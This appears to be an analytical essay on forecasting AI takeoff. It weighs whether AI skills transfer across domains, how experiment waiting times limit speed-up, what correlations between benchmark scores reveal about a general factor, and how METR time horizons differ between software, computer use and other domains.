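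Another approach compares AI's overall score with human scores instead of modelling research. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places human groups on the same scale as the ECI. On technical and scientific benchmarks, AI passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own fields in 2025, and it is forecast to reach top performers by October 2027. But some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for AI, which doesn't fit the assumption of a single scale of difficulty, so the researchers ran the analysis with and without them. The main results cover only technical and scientific skills, so a forecaster would need another conversion to apply them to work such as selling houses or running a ministry.

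### How uneven AI is within AI research

All of these models treat AI research as a few skills at most, but AI agents already do much better at some parts of it than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, the agents would complete both about 20% of the time.

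These rates don't directly measure distance. Serving code may be harder because it has to be fast as well as correct, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over. Still, the two kinds of task are surely more alike than either is like diplomacy. Both happen at the same company, on the same computers and often in the same programming languages.

For now, AI agents often need human help with long tasks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. Some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), but OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development.

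AI's abilities are uneven within software engineering too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, the predicted length of the same kind of task was closer to hours or days. An Automated Coder also has to do work that is hard to check, so success at huge tasks that are easy to check may not mean that an Automated Coder is near.

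How much this unevenness slows research depends on whether a strength in one part can make up for a weakness in another. METR (2026) used a simple formula from economics to estimate how a gain in coding affects research as a whole:

research output = code^c × other work^(1 − c)

Here c is the share of researchers' time spent on coding. If c is 0.5 and AI multiplies the amount of code by eight without helping with anything else, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that researchers can partly replace other work with more code, for example by running many quick experiments in place of a few well-chosen ones. If every project needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, making coding eight times as fast would speed up research by a factor of only 1/(0.5/8 + 0.5), or about 1.8.

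Better coding alone can therefore start a takeoff, but its speed depends more and more on the parts of research AI does worst as AI improves at the others. Those weakest parts also determine when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, since that milestone requires skill in every part of research.

How the weak parts catch up would be useful evidence about the conversion step. OpenAI's overall success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% between March and October. If the rate for serving code now rises along with the others, without special training, that would suggest a shared ability that might extend to other professions. If it rises only after OpenAI builds a large set of practice tasks for serving code, a system could become a Superhuman AI Researcher by training on one kind of work after another, and still need much more of this training before it could do most other jobs.

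## Whether each domain needs its own practice and data

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI will have to learn most kinds of work one at a time, even after it can do all AI research. In his view, nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and AI companies have no records of people doing most tasks, so getting better at learning from records won't help. Simulated practice can't replace the missing records, partly because an AI couldn't tell whether it was improving, and partly because some of the information doesn't exist until real customers, voters or opponents react. He concludes that superintelligence in most domains won't arrive until people use AI throughout the economy.

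Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep raising its test scores while getting little better at anything outside the centre.

### The forecasts Reed disputes

Only some of the forecasts that Reed cites fit the view he opposes. The *AI 2027* scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues fits because superintelligence follows the automation of coding within about a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* also fits because, as Reed describes it, automated researchers in data centres improve their algorithms until they can solve problems as distant as robotics and drone warfare.

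Reed quotes Ajeya Cotra for the extreme version of the view, that creating "sci-fi technologies" will take "only months or weeks or days". In her essay, first published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses those words to describe the classic fast-takeoff view. She compares it with a slower one, in which AI has to automate its whole physical supply chain before the feedback takes hold. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she herself expects AI to beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. It might then take a year or two to control enough robots to make its own chips. That is still very fast, but by then the AI would be running factories and learning from them.

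Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is closer to Reed than the citation suggests. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. But he counts from when AI is already smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so he assumes the breadth that Reed doubts. He also says that the speed of the outside world and the need for data limit intelligence, though he expects AI to find ways around many such limits over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disagrees with Reed more clearly, predicting that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months.

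### How much practice carries over

Reed argues that skill needs practice, and his first piece of evidence is that AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged". AI can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but is not close to being able to practise law, and he says it still loses consistently at tic-tac-toe. He thinks this unevenness mostly reflects what the training data happened to contain, and he sees no reason for it to end when AI takes over AI research.

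He also points to how companies train their models. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Mechanize, a company that builds them, describes a task as a prompt, enough time and space for a complex solution, and a grader that gives a numerical score. According to Reed, a Mechanize engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model.

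According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, more than 35 companies sell reinforcement learning environments, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites at about $20,000 each to train an agent to use the real ones. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories and concluded that making varied, high-quality tasks had become a key bottleneck. Maths and coding came first, and office workflows are now a major area of growth.

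In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) says he thinks these purchases reveal what AI companies believe. He argues that such training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, since people don't practice every program they might need before starting work. An automated AI researcher wouldn't need to make slides either, so a company that expected one to solve on-the-job learning soon could skip training models to make them.

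The purchases are weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Five hundred imitation websites at $20,000 each cost $10 million, which is little for a large AI company to spend on a product it can sell this year. Patel also accepts that teaching a model common tools once is more efficient than having it relearn them for every customer.

Amodei denies that RL training aims to cover every skill. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that RL is repeating the history of pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and generalised badly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects RL to generalise better too as its tasks become more varied, and says that training on tasks with checkable answers already helps considerably with tasks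 that have none. Reed considers the comparison with GPT-2 weak. He had expected companies to show much better evidence of generalisation after more than a year of heavy investment in RL.

Robotics gives some support to Amodei. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that the start-up Sunday got better results by first training a large general model and then tuning it on a small amount of its own data. The gains in reliability carried over to homes that were new to the robot. Patel had used robotics as an example of slow, separate learning, with companies going into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes. Sunday's robot still needed practice, but much less in each new place than Patel's example implies.

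### Why coding is an exception

Reed thinks AI improved so quickly at coding because code is text. A program's text is the program itself, so a model that learns to predict code is practising the job. For most other work, the internet contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps. There is no equivalent of the code-sharing site GitHub for closing an investment round or negotiating with a militia.

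He compares training on descriptions to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. His own test case is the card game Dominion. Although plenty of strategy advice exists online and Anthropic's Claude writes convincingly about the game, Claude doesn't play it very well. Training a model to produce advice that looks good doesn't require it to learn which advice wins.

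To show how much the records matter, Reed imagines that the internet had never existed. He guesses that teaching AI to code would then have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, even with today's researchers and computers. He thinks we are in that position for most tasks. Better sample efficiency, which means learning more from each example, wouldn't help, because a company with no examples would still have nothing to train on even if a new method cut the number needed from a million to a thousand.

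This argument overlooks that there can be useful data about a task even when there are no records of it. Chess commentary contains the rules, many positions and the names of the winners. A system that worked out the rules could play against itself, which is how the real AlphaZero learned without any human games. Reed assumes that G, the transfer gap in the earlier formula, is large for most tasks. That is plausible for negotiating with a militia but much less so for bookkeeping, which resembles work that AI has already practised.

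People also start jobs they have never done before, and Amodei thinks models can do something similar by reading. He told Patel that a million tokens of context can amount to days or weeks of human reading, and that few users complain that a coding agent hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel answered that few other jobs have a written memory like a codebase, and that his video editors take months to learn his tastes and his audience's.

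The newsletter Interconnects predicts that longer contexts and better retrieval of stored information will make AI systems' behavior "indistinguishable from continual learning", in which a model keeps improving as it works. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel doubts that stored notes can achieve this and imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each student tries to play it once and leaves notes for the next. Patel argues that no set of notes will let a beginner play well at the first attempt.

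How closely learning the saxophone resembles learning an office job depends on how much of the job people can write down. A customer's billing rules are easy to write down, but it is harder to explain how to tell whether a dot on a particular laboratory's slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. Patel heard an AI researcher tell a biologist that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replied that workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job.

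Patel and Amodei both expect continual learning to arrive, but at different times. In December 2025, Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, while Amodei said in early 2026 that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major gap.

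Reed also objects that automated researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they could, for example, keep all chess out of a model's training and then measure how quickly the model learned it with each method. They could do the same with any subject in which they could score performance. Human brains can learn tax law even though they evolved without any contact with it. Reed's objection holds only if good learning methods, as well as skills, differ greatly from one domain to another.

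### Simulated practice

A simulation helps only if its scores reflect real performance. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of software repairs. If grading is that unreliable in coding, an isolated AI would find it even harder to measure its progress at politics or running restaurants.

Even experts can miss faults in AI work at first. A researcher at METR (2026) re-examined a piece of AI work involving the card game Slay the Spire and found moderate problems that the original scoring had missed. Some might be noticeable only to an experienced player. The researcher's impression is that AI work often looks good at first and worse on closer examination, whereas a first look at human work is more informative.

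Simulated workplaces have had limitations that engineers can fix. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* called the environments of the time rudimentary and compared training in them to learning the job with no internet access and at most two colleagues. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate* reports that the company's founders expect such environments will eventually be enough to train an AI for any job done on a computer, though they think this is years away.

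Reed thinks some information can't be obtained from any simulator. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that people reveal what they want through what they buy and do, so nobody can copy that information into a data centre beforehand. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. By about the fifth minute, the plan he spent weeks making has almost nothing to do with the game.

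The point about preferences is sound, but it applies to people too. A product designer doesn't know what customers will want next year either. An AI could match or beat the designer's first guess using the same past sales figures, then learn from the market as the designer does. Missing information prevents an AI from being perfect, but not from matching the best humans. A simulator can also help without fully replacing experience. Pilots who train in a flight simulator still have to fly, but they need fewer hours in the air.

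### Pooling what many copies learn

AI systems could also collect their own data. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has laboratory robots or people run them. Reed allows that an AI company could do something similar by building its own factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He expects this to be slow and expensive, so progress would still depend on how quickly the company could get involved in the real economy.

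This makes his conclusion less dramatic than it first appears. Millions of people already give AI companies' products work to do, and Reed notes that Anthropic uses its own products for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work. If AI is already in wide use when it automates AI research, the need for deployment may cause little delay, as long as customers let companies learn from the results.

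Patel thinks deployment itself could cause an intelligence explosion. Copies of a model would do different jobs, learn from them and combine what they learned, so one model would in effect learn every job at once. Working for a month, 10,000 copies would gain more than 800 years of experience. In a passage Zvi quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel says this "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" might happen even without further progress in algorithms.

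Patel's scenario doesn't require domains to be close. Even if nothing learned in sales helped in medicine, some copies of the model could practise sales while others practised medicine, and the combined model would have both skills. Carry-over between domains would still reduce the experience needed in each job.

Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand consulting agents would each learn a lot and the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He also predicts that early versions of continual learning will be partial and that rivals will soon copy them. Merging what many separately updated copies have learned into one model may be harder than updating a single copy, though he thinks developers will manage it.

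If Reed and Patel are right, the outside world would get more warning, because people would see AI doing a job before it became superhuman at it. Competition might also shorten the time a company keeps its best model to itself. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. If models learned mainly from deployment, a company that waited that long would give up four months of learning to competitors.

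### Waiting for experiments

Some information is slow to get even for an AI with full access to the world. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tried to work out how much intelligence can speed up a search that depends on experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treats intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test next. A searcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that a given test pays off is

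π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

The "intelligence multiplier" is the ratio between two searchers' chances:

M = π(β_high) / π(β_low)

Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligent searcher and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If half the hypotheses are productive, M = 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, because even random choices often succeed. If only one in a hundred is productive, M = 0.901/0.109, or about 8.3. M can never exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9, however hard the problem is.

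Luuk then simulated searches in which the searcher could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. In an easy search, the ordinary searcher took 22 steps on average and the superintelligent one took 12. When he added three useless hypotheses for every real one, the ordinary searcher took 98 steps and the superintelligent one took 13. The multiplier rose from 1.8 to 7.5 almost entirely because the ordinary searcher became slower.

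He calls the result a "fast-takeoff dilemma". Intelligence gives a large advantage only where most ideas fail, but even there results may not come quickly, because the searcher still has to wait for the tests that matter. In his physical scenario, where each test takes 100 units of time, the superintelligent searcher finished in 979 units and the ordinary one in 8,753. If a test took three months, they would finish in about two and a half years and 22 years. A searcher that chose perfectly would finish only about two months sooner than the superintelligent one.

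This is a good argument against the kind of takeoff Luuk is criticising, which depends on new physical technology and lasts days or weeks, but a poor one against a takeoff that lasts a few years, since doing 22 years of research in two and a half would be extraordinary. The chosen values of β also determine the ceiling of 9. If the ordinary searcher finds the best hypothesis 0.9% of the time instead of 10%, the ceiling is 100, and the multiplier in the physical simulation is 55.

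The model assumes that tests take the same time for every searcher and happen one after another. It also assumes that each test settles a single hypothesis and gives no information about the rest, which excludes a kind of carry-over that a general intelligence might be good at. Luuk replies that more informative experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, but that factor could matter a great deal. If each test settled three hypotheses instead of one, two and a half years would become about ten months. He acknowledges that the simulation leaves out better instruments, which could make later tests much faster.

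Running experiments in parallel saves time, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A thousand three-month experiments would take 250 years one at a time, or two and a half years if scientists can run them in ten rounds of a hundred. More laboratories won't shorten that unless fewer rounds are enough. Amodei is open to AI making 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year because of this waiting.

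Amodei thinks that many important discoveries don't depend on each other, and that some were delayed more by the lack of an idea than by the lack of an experiment. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. A LessWrong reader who thought Amodei was too cautious asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid the remaining physical bottlenecks.

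Whether a domain needs its own practice and data probably depends on the technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes forecasters for giving much thought to how capable AI will become but hardly any to how difficult particular inventions are. It gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not. He ruled out gunpowder without test flights, but it took another 41 years for a rocket to reach space.

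### Far apart, or slow to learn about

Two claims are easy to confuse in this debate: that domains are far apart, and that information about them is slow to obtain. When each trial has to wait for the one before, they affect different parts of a simple product:

time to learn a domain = number of trials still needed × time per trial

Carry-over reduces the number of trials a system needs, but not the time each trial takes. If learning a domain from scratch takes 1,000 trials, a system with a carry-over of 0.9 needs 100.

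| | One second per trial | One day per trial |
|---|---|---|
| No carry-over (1,000 trials) | 17 minutes | 2.7 years |
| Carry-over of 0.9 (100 trials) | 100 seconds | 100 days |

A system can learn a distant domain in minutes but need months for a nearby one, if feedback arrives much faster in the distant domain. AlphaZero needed separate training for chess and Go, but it could play millions of games against itself within days. By contrast, designing a new mRNA vaccine is a short step once the technique exists, but the COVID vaccines took nine months to win approval, which Amodei considers unusually quick.

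Reed's claim that skill needs practice is mostly about the distance between domains. His claims about missing records and unknown preferences, and Luuk's claim about experiments, are mostly about information. Someone convinced that a general intelligence exists can reject the first claim and accept the others. That person should expect AI to master software and mathematics at almost the same time, and to take much longer over drug development or anything else that has to wait for cells, customers or courts.

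Researchers could tell the two obstacles apart by giving an AI and human experts the same small amount of new data from an unfamiliar field, such as the first month's results from a new laboratory. If the AI learned as much from it as the experts did, the obstacle would be the shortage of data. If it learned much less, faster experiments would help, but the AI would still need far more of them than a person.

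## What correlations between AI test scores show

Comparing how an AI and human experts learn from new data would take a purpose-built experiment, but researchers have already tested hundreds of AI models on dozens of benchmarks. Models that do well at mathematics mostly also do well at coding and science questions. This pattern may reflect one shared ability, but a company that worked on every subject separately would produce much the same pattern.

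### From dozens of benchmarks to one number

Researchers usually summarise a large table of scores with principal component analysis (PCA). With two benchmarks, each model can be shown as a dot on a chart, with its maths score along the bottom and its coding score up the side. If the two scores rise together, the dots form a long, thin cloud. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first component, and a model's position along it can be used in place of both scores. The second component runs at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. The calculation is the same with forty benchmarks, though the chart would have forty dimensions.

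How much of the total spread, or variance, the first component holds depends on how closely the scores correlate. If K benchmarks use the same scale and every pair correlates at r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair among four benchmarks correlates at 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in standardized scores. It would still explain 25% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, so the percentage means little without the number of benchmarks.

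Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) differently, in a way that resembles chess ratings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

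A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once, without using release dates or training compute. Epoch AI then fixes the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The method, which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), can compare two models that have no tests in common, as long as other models link their tests.

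The ECI formula has only one C for each model, so it assumes a common factor and can't show that one exists. Suppose two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope. A model that scores 90% on one and 10% on the other gets the same rating as a model that scores 50% on both. Epoch AI calls the single number "over-simplified". *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of the gaps on the scale also depends on the choice of S-curve. Ten points at the bottom of the scale may therefore not be the same improvement as ten points at the top.

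### How much one factor explains

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explains about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar across science questions, coding, contest mathematics and common-sense puzzles, so models that score higher on it tend to be better at more or less everything.

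The second component is much weaker and borderline distinguishable from noise. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio. It gives negative weight to video, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. A colleague of the post's author recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

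The figure of one half is rough. Many models had no scores on many of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This probably makes the scores look more regular than they are.

Comparing benchmarks in pairs gives a similar result. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and measured how well each pair of rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The method notes on the same page swap these two figures, apparently by mistake.) The drop between categories would probably be bigger if models specialised heavily.

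Some of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. The models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer of those two higher. Some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied how the common factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. For those models, one factor explained 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40–60% for human test-takers.

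Krakauer then divided the models by release date and used four of the benchmarks. The factor's share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next half-year, and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. He interprets the decline as growing specialisation.

The last group had only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were. One unusual model could also change the result a great deal. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor with so few models.

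Even a larger group might show the same fall without any specialisation. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a skill specific to that test, with a variance of 9 for general ability and 1 for each specific skill. Any two tests then correlate at 9/10, and the first component of four tests accounts for 92.5% of the variance. Among models of similar general ability, where its variance is only 1 and the specific skills vary as before, the correlation falls to 1/2 and the share to 62.5%. These invented numbers nearly reproduce Krakauer's result, although the skills are related in the same way in both cases. When he kept the old models in the sample and added new ones in order of release, the factor's share on the same four benchmarks stayed above 90% and ended at 93%.

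Krakauer's most useful result comes from removing the effect of time. Release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each of the five benchmarks. After he subtracted a straight-line trend from each, one factor still explained 77% of the remaining variance. Models of the same age therefore also tend to do well or badly on all five. But subtracting the trend doesn't remove differences in spending. A large model from a rich company will usually beat a small one from the same month at most tasks, whether or not those tasks have anything in common.

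Krakauer also removed the common factor from the scores. Harder mathematics then correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with coding, while seven of the ten correlations turned negative. He interprets this pattern as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. But the negative correlations are largely a mathematical result of removing the factor. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in it, so the remainders of each model's scores must sum to roughly zero, which pushes the average correlation to about −1/4. Krakauer's average is −0.24. Which pairs stay positive is still informative, but the correlation between mathematics and science was unstable, dropping from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next.

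In a larger study that Krakauer cites, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a general factor accounted for a smaller share of the variance, about 66%. They preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence" because it seemed more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the main factor |
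|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, complete results | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with release date removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests, numbers of tests and statistical methods. Every study finds a strong common factor, but it never explains all the variation in scores.

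Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested how much the rest matters. They used answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard to compare six possible structures behind performance on six benchmarks. When a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark was given one right and one wrong answer not used to fit it, it rated the right one as more likely to be correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. Six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark, also reached 95%, although they were the worst at reproducing the correlations in the data. A general factor therefore helps to explain why scores on different benchmarks are correlated, but adds little to a prediction about one benchmark when the model's other answers on that benchmark are available. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, since many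 of the models were modified copies of a few base models.

Another option is to score each model on several abilities and treat each benchmark as drawing on a mixture of them. This handles tests such as ARC-AGI better than a single scale does, since its abstract puzzles are easy for most people and hard for many models. One attempt in summer 2026 found four axes, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests, but only 6% of the cells in its table contained scores. Without added assumptions about which test-takers should outperform which others, repeated runs produced different axes.

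### Two worlds with the same scores

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities. Customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately.

Suppose a company's models score 40 in both maths and coding one year, 60 in both the next, and 80 in both the year after. In the deep world, its researchers twice improved a single ability that raised both scores. In the contingent world, a maths team and a coding team each added 20 points a year. The scores correlate perfectly in both worlds, but carry-over from coding to maths is close to 1 in the deep world and 0 in the contingent one. The company could find out which world it is in by stopping all work on maths for a year and seeing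 whether the maths score still rises.

Anthropic's models come close to a natural version of this experiment. The company focused on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at it but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak because the component barely stands out from noise and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much effort went into mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, though it accepts that such training might still generalise well.

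Some evidence favours the deep world. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of fairly uncurated web text and overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), apparently because of reasoning models. One change in method seems to have helped with several kinds of task at once. But these measures rely heavily on mathematics and coding. Developers can check answers automatically in those fields and had trained the reasoning models on them directly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the ECI and the time horizon might share a measurement flaw, so one doesn't fully confirm the other.

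The choice of benchmarks also affects the correlations. A test that every model fails, or every model passes, can't rank them, so researchers prefer tests on which current models do moderately well. The resulting correlations cover tasks that AI is partway through learning and provide little evidence about how those tasks relate to ones it can't yet begin to do.

A better test would use an unusual benchmark, one that no developer had prepared for. If scores on it still followed the common factor, the deep world would look more likely. Epoch AI likes this idea but points out that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

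A forecaster who looked only at the benchmark table would expect steady improvement in every skill in both worlds. The forecasts for the two worlds would differ if spending fell or if one skill suddenly improved. In the contingent world, broad progress lasts only as long as developers can pay for it, and a breakthrough in coding doesn't improve other skills.

### Measuring unevenness

A strong common factor in AI test scores doesn't rule out jaggedness, the unevenness of an AI's abilities compared with people's, so jaggedness needs its own measure. If every model scored twenty points lower on vision than on coding, the two scores could still correlate perfectly.

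Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index based on human scores. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They limit z to between −3 and 3 so that one vastly superhuman skill can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks. It is 0 if the model is above people by the same amount at everything, or below them by the same amount at everything.

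In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics contest where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z was 1.99. On visual puzzles it scored 41%, compared with a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so its z was −1.02. J was therefore about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro's z values were 2.29 and 0.47, which gives a J of 0.91. Its abilities were smoother than Gemini 2.5 Pro's because it improved more on the visual puzzles, where the earlier model was weak.

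Two tasks are enough only to illustrate the method. Capping z at 3 can also hide differences between tasks as AI improves. A system that is 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another gets a z of 3 for both and a J of 0, as if it were perfectly even. A falling J also doesn't show whether visual reasoning improved because of a shared ability or because Google worked on it.

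Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering, while keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index. The gap between a model's domain rating and its general rating shows how lopsided it is compared with other models, and no human scores are needed to calculate it.

### Time horizons in different domains

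Time horizons measure AI performance in every domain on one scale, the time a task takes a person. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied them to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and estimates of how long people need for each task. The method assumes that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, which is about 1.8 on METR's own software tasks. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon, which succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, should succeed at about 23% of four-hour tasks. For benchmarks with only an overall published score, METR assumed the same factor as on its software tasks, so some of the horizons are very approximate.

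In early 2025, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software tasks, mathematics contests and science questions, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons doubled about every 20 months. The method didn't work well for video, because questions about long videos were hardly more difficult than questions about short ones.

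The gap for computer use may have had a fairly simple cause. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use tests, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If so, the models lacked one ability rather than a whole body of knowledge about using computers. Inaccurate clicks don't so easily explain the poor results on WebArena, the other test, where agents could work from a web page's underlying structure.

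Software horizons have since grown much longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

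The same update reported a new gap between how well models do work that a computer can check and how well they do work that takes judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

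### From a ratio to a lag

If two domains have the same doubling time, the ratio between their horizons stays constant, and the weaker domain follows the stronger one at a fixed delay:

lag = log₂(ratio) × doubling time

A hundredfold gap between the software and computer-use horizons is about 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would reach today's software horizon in about 27 months. A fortyfold gap would take about 21 months to close. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind.

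The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. The table uses the latest reported rate, the four-month rate, the long-run rate of 196 days that METR (2026) measured for software, and the rate for self-driving.

| Doubling time of the weaker domain | Lag for a 40-fold gap | Lag for a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 4 months | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 196 days | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |
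| 20 months | 8.9 years | 11.1 years |

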